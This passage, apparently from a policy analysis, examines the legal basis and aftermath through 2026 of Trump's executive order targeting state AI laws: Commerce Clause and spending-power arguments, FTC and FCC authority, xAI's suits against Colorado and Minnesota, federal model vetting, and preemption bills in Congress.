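Lawyers on both sides agreed that the order could not itself override state law. The administration's best reply is that Trump only gave instructions to officials and did not try to override state law. R Street, which supported him, wrote that the order was "not one single rule for AI".

This reply is correct, but any action the officials then take needs its own legal basis. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) pointed out that the Justice Department gained no new power to sue. To challenge a state law, it must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. Bullock expected the task force to find few state AI laws that existing federal regulations preempt, because the federal government had regulated so little of AI.

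### The dormant Commerce Clause

Sacks suggested on 9 December that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has power over interstate commerce. But that power belongs to Congress, which had not used it to override these laws. The task force would have to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which the Constitution limits state interference with interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law. Courts use it mainly against states that favour their own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledged that few AI proposals discriminate openly against outsiders, so their argument depends on showing that the burden is excessive.

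The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever farmers raised them. The state buys about 13% of the country's pork, and producers could not easily separate pigs meant for California from the rest, so the ban threatened to change farming nationwide. The Supreme Court still rejected the producers' challenge, holding that effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law unconstitutional.

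Perault and Ramaswamy replied that *Ross* left room for a case against AI laws. Six of the nine justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. The Court also stressed that pork producers could change all their production, separate part of it or leave California. An open-source developer, by contrast, has no reliable way to keep its model out of New York. However, Perault and Ramaswamy overstated their support when they wrote that four justices would have struck down the pork law, because those justices would have sent the case back to a lower court.

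Older cases help the administration more. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Court struck down a state limit on train length because a railway had to break up its trains at the border or obey the strictest state's limit along the whole route. Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a post on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, described the internet as a natural fit for this line of cases. At least one appeals court has also continued to limit a state's reach since *Ross*. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled drug prices in sales outside the state. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* cited that ruling on behalf of start-ups. A state AI law that governed a deal made entirely elsewhere might fail for the same reason, but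 a law that applies only when a company offers its model in the state looks more like the California pork ban in *Ross*.

The 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* responded to complaints about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that companies can now adapt online services to each state. It relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites. *Paxton* was a free-speech case, so it supports the argument only indirectly. The argument works for a chatbot company, which can show a required notice only to users in one state, but not for a developer whose model anyone can download.

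If a case reached the *Pike* test, a judge would have to decide whether a safety law does enough good to justify its burdens. *Pike* concerned an Arizona rule that made growers pack their cantaloupes in Arizona, and the Court distinguished that rule from safety legislation. Bullock thought it unlikely that a federal judge would overrule New York's legislature on the benefits of the RAISE Act. Andreessen Horowitz lawyers Ramaswamy and Perault later conceded in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges "almost never have the data" to do this weighing well.

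The Justice Department might also be the wrong plaintiff. According to Notice & Comment, businesses that lose money usually bring these cases, and the federal executive has rarely if ever done so. Letting the executive sue could give the president a power over commerce that the Constitution assigns to Congress. AI companies could sue instead, but they had not challenged the best-known state AI laws. Bullock took this as a sign that the task force would find few good targets, and the Brennan Center argued that laws the industry had not contested were probably sound. In December it was too early to infer much from the lack of suits, because the Colorado AI Act and SB 53 had not yet taken effect and the RAISE Act was still unsigned when Trump issued the order.

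### Broadband money and other grants

The administration based its funding threat on the 2021 statute that created BEAD. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, may approve a state's spending plan only if the plan is in "the public interest" and serves the statute's purposes. The administration argues that AI applications give people a reason to use fast networks, so state laws that burden AI undermine the programme.

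In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) argues that states have the better reading of the BEAD statute. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. Congress set each state's share by a formula based on how many places lack broadband, and if a state fails to use its money, NTIA must redistribute it under the same formula. An agency that could refuse money over an unrelated law could override that formula. By the same logic, it could punish states for regulating cryptocurrency, which also uses fast networks. Courts expect Congress to state grant conditions unambiguously, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI.

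The government's strongest defence is procedural. The statute exempts NTIA's decisions from ordinary administrative-law review and requires the court hearing a challenge to uphold them unless they involve corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that a decision beyond NTIA's powers falls outside this rule, but the Supreme Court recently described that kind of exception as narrow.

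States could also invoke the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must give states clear notice, relate to the programme's purpose and not coerce them. Bullock considered a coercion claim arguable, while McGrail thought it would probably fail. The Supreme Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states risked more than 10% of their budgets. West Virginia, among the most exposed states, risked roughly $570 million, about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget.

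A November 2025 ruling favoured the states. The Transportation Department had required grant recipients to cooperate in enforcing immigration law, and a federal court in Rhode Island held that this condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the Constitution's spending clause. States could not easily use the arbitrariness argument against NTIA, because of BEAD's exemption.

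Whether agencies can withhold other discretionary grants over state AI laws depends on what each grant's statute allows. Bullock expected that they could not withhold most of these grants, but thought they might be free to withhold some for almost any reason. In *Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI Framework*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance shared the administration's goal of stopping hostile state rules but objected to the "weaponization of federal funding".

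### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC's authority is the weakest part of the plan. The Communications Act lets the agency regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had said it was "taking a look" at its powers. The administration can reply that section 6 only requires the FCC to consider whether to adopt a disclosure standard, but the agency would need authority from Congress to adopt one that overrides state law. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own statute, and they require clear authorisation for decisions of great economic or political importance. Bullock quoted Lawrence Spiwak, a firm supporter of preemption, who called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

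The FTC has clear authority over deception, but Bullock doubted that laws like Colorado's require it. The Colorado AI Act forbids only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so it could require a false answer only if another valid law already did. Even a false answer is not necessarily deceptive if the company tells consumers enough to avoid misleading them. The administration can point to FTC guidance, published under President Biden, that treated the sale or use of racially biased algorithms as a possible violation of the FTC Act. That guidance supports federal enforcement against companies, but not preemption of state law. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its deception power to preempt a state civil-rights or consumer-protection law. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance also objected that letting the FTC rule on which outputs are "truthful" could itself threaten free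 speech.

### Could the order deter states anyway?

Several critics thought the administration could discourage state laws even if it lost every case. Billen predicted a "huge" chilling effect because states would fear attacks from Washington. Bullock thought the funding threat was the most effective part of the order because a dispute could hold up a state's broadband money for years. Poor rural states need that money more than California or New York does, and Republican politicians have more reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, therefore expected Democratic states to keep regulating while Republican states fell behind.

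Evidence from December mostly suggested that the order was not deterring states. On 15 December, Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to expect states to keep passing and enforcing AI laws. LexisNexis (2025) reported the next day that state leaders "appear undeterred", and quoted a Pennsylvania state senator who said they could not wait for Congress to protect young people online. DeSantis was still promoting his bill. In Colorado, Representative Brianna Titone planned to amend the AI act, but the state had been trying to revise it long before the signing.

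These reactions were poor evidence of whether the order would deter states from regulating AI. They came mostly from politicians already committed to AI legislation, when few legislatures were in session. Legislators who drop a bill also seldom announce it. The Commerce Department had not yet listed any state law as onerous, so no state had been forced to choose between its AI law and its broadband funding.

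## January to December 2026: what the order led to

Almost a year later, states still did not have to make that choice, because Commerce had apparently never published its list. The administration's main legal steps were supporting two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and proposing the policy statement that the order required from the FTC.

| Task in the order | Outcome by early December 2026 |
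|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | The Attorney General created it on 9 January |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | Commerce missed the 11 March deadline, with no sign of a list since |
| Notice on BEAD non-deployment funds | Missed the same deadline; states still lacked guidance on most of the money |
| Conditions on other grants | No known case of a state losing money |
| FCC disclosure proceeding | No sign of one; the deadline depends on the Commerce list |
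| FTC policy statement | The FTC proposed one on 1 July but had not adopted it by late November |
| Recommendation to Congress | The White House published it on 20 March; Congress has not acted on it |

### Missed deadlines and frozen broadband money

The Attorney General created the task force one day before the deadline, in a short memorandum to staff titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General is vice-chair. The memorandum repeats the order's grounds for suing but does not name a state law to challenge.

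All three tasks due on 11 March were late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that Commerce had not produced the list or the BEAD notice, and that the FTC had not issued its statement. A White House official promised progress in the coming weeks and months. The FTC acted in July, but Commerce apparently did not. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the order, the March recommendation to Congress and the FTC's proposal as the year's main attempts to override state AI laws. It mentioned no Commerce list or FCC proceeding.

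The threat to broadband money also lost much of its immediate force because NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, was already withholding the money from every state. NTIA had put the non-deployment funds on hold months before Trump signed the order, and while the freeze lasts, a state cannot get its money by repealing an AI law. POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, a post by a broadband consultant, reports that the agency has since released only a small part, for building more networks. To use it, states must check a list of eligible addresses, hear challenges to the map, get NTIA's approval and then hold a 90-day bidding round. The consultant doubted that internet providers would see any of this money before 2028. He also suspected NTIA of using the process to put off a decision on the rest, though this is speculation.

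Republican states would lose the most from a permanent refusal. Texas is due about $2 billion, North Carolina $1.1 billion and Georgia $1 billion. In December 2025 two Republican senators, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, introduced a bill to make NTIA release the funds, and two Kentucky Republicans introduced a matching bill in the House. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report of 14 June carried by ABC News, found no indication that the White House had withheld other federal grants from any state over an AI law.

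### The Colorado case

On 9 April xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop the Colorado AI Act before it took effect on 30 June. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) set out the company's four constitutional claims. xAI argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok. It also argued that the act violated the dormant Commerce Clause because it reached any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident and its burdens were clearly excessive. Finally, it claimed that the act's terms were too vague and that the act violated equal protection.

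The Justice Department asked to join the suit on 24 April, and the court agreed. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The department relied only on equal protection and made two arguments:

- **The act compelled discrimination.** It made companies responsible for unintended differences in outcome between groups. To avoid liability, they would have to adjust their models with race and sex in mind. In hiring or admissions, where one applicant's gain is another's loss, that would mean deliberately disadvantaging someone.
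- **The act authorised discrimination.** It exempted AI systems used to widen a pool of applicants in order "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The act's wording weakens both arguments, because it covered only "unlawful" differences in outcome and its exemption could not excuse a company from federal civil-rights law. No court ruled on either point. Barnes & Thornburg thought a win for the department could limit the power of other states, and even of federal agencies, to require demographic balancing in AI systems.

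Relying on equal protection helped the department because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it join equal protection cases when the Attorney General certifies their public importance. It therefore avoided the question of whether the federal executive can sue under the dormant Commerce Clause. It is unclear whether the task force was responsible for the intervention. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, noted that the department's press release did not mention the task force, and the department did not answer when Axios asked. However, the department's complaint cited the order's policy.

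Colorado replaced the act instead of defending it. Weiser agreed not to enforce it, or investigate violations, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. A magistrate judge approved the agreement. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, LawFuel reported. Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, before the court had ruled on any substantive issue.

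The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell consumers when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the detailed impact assessments, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explained. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggested that the change might make some or all of the claims in the suit moot. The suit was still pending in October, when Weiser's office was preparing a hearing on rules for the new law, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

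Colorado is the best example of a state retreating under federal pressure, though that pressure was probably not the main cause. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traced the new law to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and business. The legislature had already postponed the old act, Polis and Weiser had both criticised it, and its 30 June start date gave everyone a reason to hurry. The lawsuit may have added urgency, since legislators introduced the replacement a week after the department intervened.

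### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

The department's next filing concerned a Minnesota law banning AI tools that let users "nudify" photographs of identifiable people. Minnesota enacted the law in May by a combined vote of 197 to 1. The operator of a website or app faces a penalty of up to $500,000 even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted lawful speech.

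On 18 August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it comment on a case without joining it. In the filing, described in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department said it shared Minnesota's aim but that federal law was narrower, since it punishes only knowing conduct and, for images of adults, requires a lack of consent. The department also wrote that Minnesota's definition of intimate parts was so broad that the ban could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department cited the December order. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose post makes him vice-chair of the task force, signed the filing.

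Minnesota had passed the ban partly to stop AI tools from producing sexual images of children. Sacks had promised at the signing to protect "kid safety", but he had left his White House post by June, and the department entered the case despite his promise.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quoted his ruling that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". Frank also held that xAI's long delay in suing suggested it did not face irreparable harm. xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). This is the most significant court order against a state law the department has opposed,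 but it is hard to credit to the department because xAI's own case rested on free speech and the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted.

xAI sued first in both states. It had also sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge refused to block that law, and xAI's appeal was pending in April. The Justice Department created another AI task force in November, but that one coordinates enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

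### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explained how the FTC developed the order's argument that some state laws require deception. In the FTC's account, AI companies promise customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal deceives its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Ordinary mistakes by a model do not count as deception.

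The FTC's main example was Colorado. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed the original act, but the FTC argued that the replacement raised similar concerns because a developer might still be liable when a customer used its product to discriminate. A developer that quietly adjusted its model to avoid this risk could be misleading its users.

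The FTC accepted that clear disclosure to users can prevent deception. This undermines its case for preemption, because a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by making the disclosure. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, argued that this leaves only the claim that state laws obstruct the purposes of federal law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had called the doctrine behind that claim "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty, who advised Ferguson's Democratic predecessor Lina Khan, also pointed out that the FTC wrote only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation, without saying that any particular law does.

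Arnold & Porter gave the argument slightly more credit, saying that state laws might push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully, and that the FTC could call this an obstacle to federal policy. The firm also expected companies to object that words such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives" are too vague, and that the policy could punish protected speech. Moriarty thought the proposal could increase regulation of AI companies, because a future FTC could apply the same reasoning about implied promises to privacy or paid product recommendations.

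EPIC told the FTC on 31 July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still described the FTC's policy statement as proposed.

### What the states did

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June. New York's RAISE Act became law before the end of 2025. Illinois legislators then almost unanimously passed a stricter bill, which includes an independent auditor. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." Republican- and Democratic-led states restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. Connecticut employers have had to disclose since October whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according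 to Mills.

The bills did become narrower. The Associated Press found that legislators had moved away from broad attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. The order attacked this kind of law most directly. But the change is weak evidence that the order deterred anyone, because governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed such measures as too hard on the industry.

There is better evidence of direct lobbying. Axios reported in April that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to get them to change AI bills it disliked, and described the result as "whack-a-mole". Some of those states may have weakened or dropped bills in response, though Axios did not name any. The White House could have made these calls without the executive order, but the order's threat to states' broadband money may have made them more persuasive.

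### Federal vetting of new models

On 2 June, Trump signed a different order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which moved the federal government closer to the "one central source of approval" he had promised. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) explains that the order rules out any mandatory licence.

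Sacks had tried to stop it. In late May the White House had invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical order, with a 90-day window, but cancelled the event after overnight pressure from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Sacks, by then the former AI adviser, reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted".

The vetting soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. The closest thing to an approval requirement for developers of the leading models therefore came from the federal government, not from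 a state. Federal vetting did not replace state rules, so a developer that satisfies federal officials must still publish the reports that California requires.

### Congress after the order

On 20 March, the White House published its legislative framework, the recommendation that the order required. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws. Axios judged the four-page document more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

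Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed draft on 4 June, a 269-page bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. It would have displaced California's AB 2013 and moved the rules on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, with state attorneys general helping to enforce them. Unlike the moratorium, it paired preemption with federal requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day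 for violating the bill's safety requirements.

Safety groups objected that states would lose the power to go further. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

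Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections and will control it from January. On 19 November Trahan published a revised version of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would make the federal rules a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. This would meet Carson's objection but not the industry's main complaint, because companies could still face different strict rules in different states. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast listed as unresolved.

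Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compared the revised bill with two other proposals pending on 4 December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill comes closest to the central approval that Trump described in the Oval Office, because it would require developers to get federal permission before releasing an advanced model.
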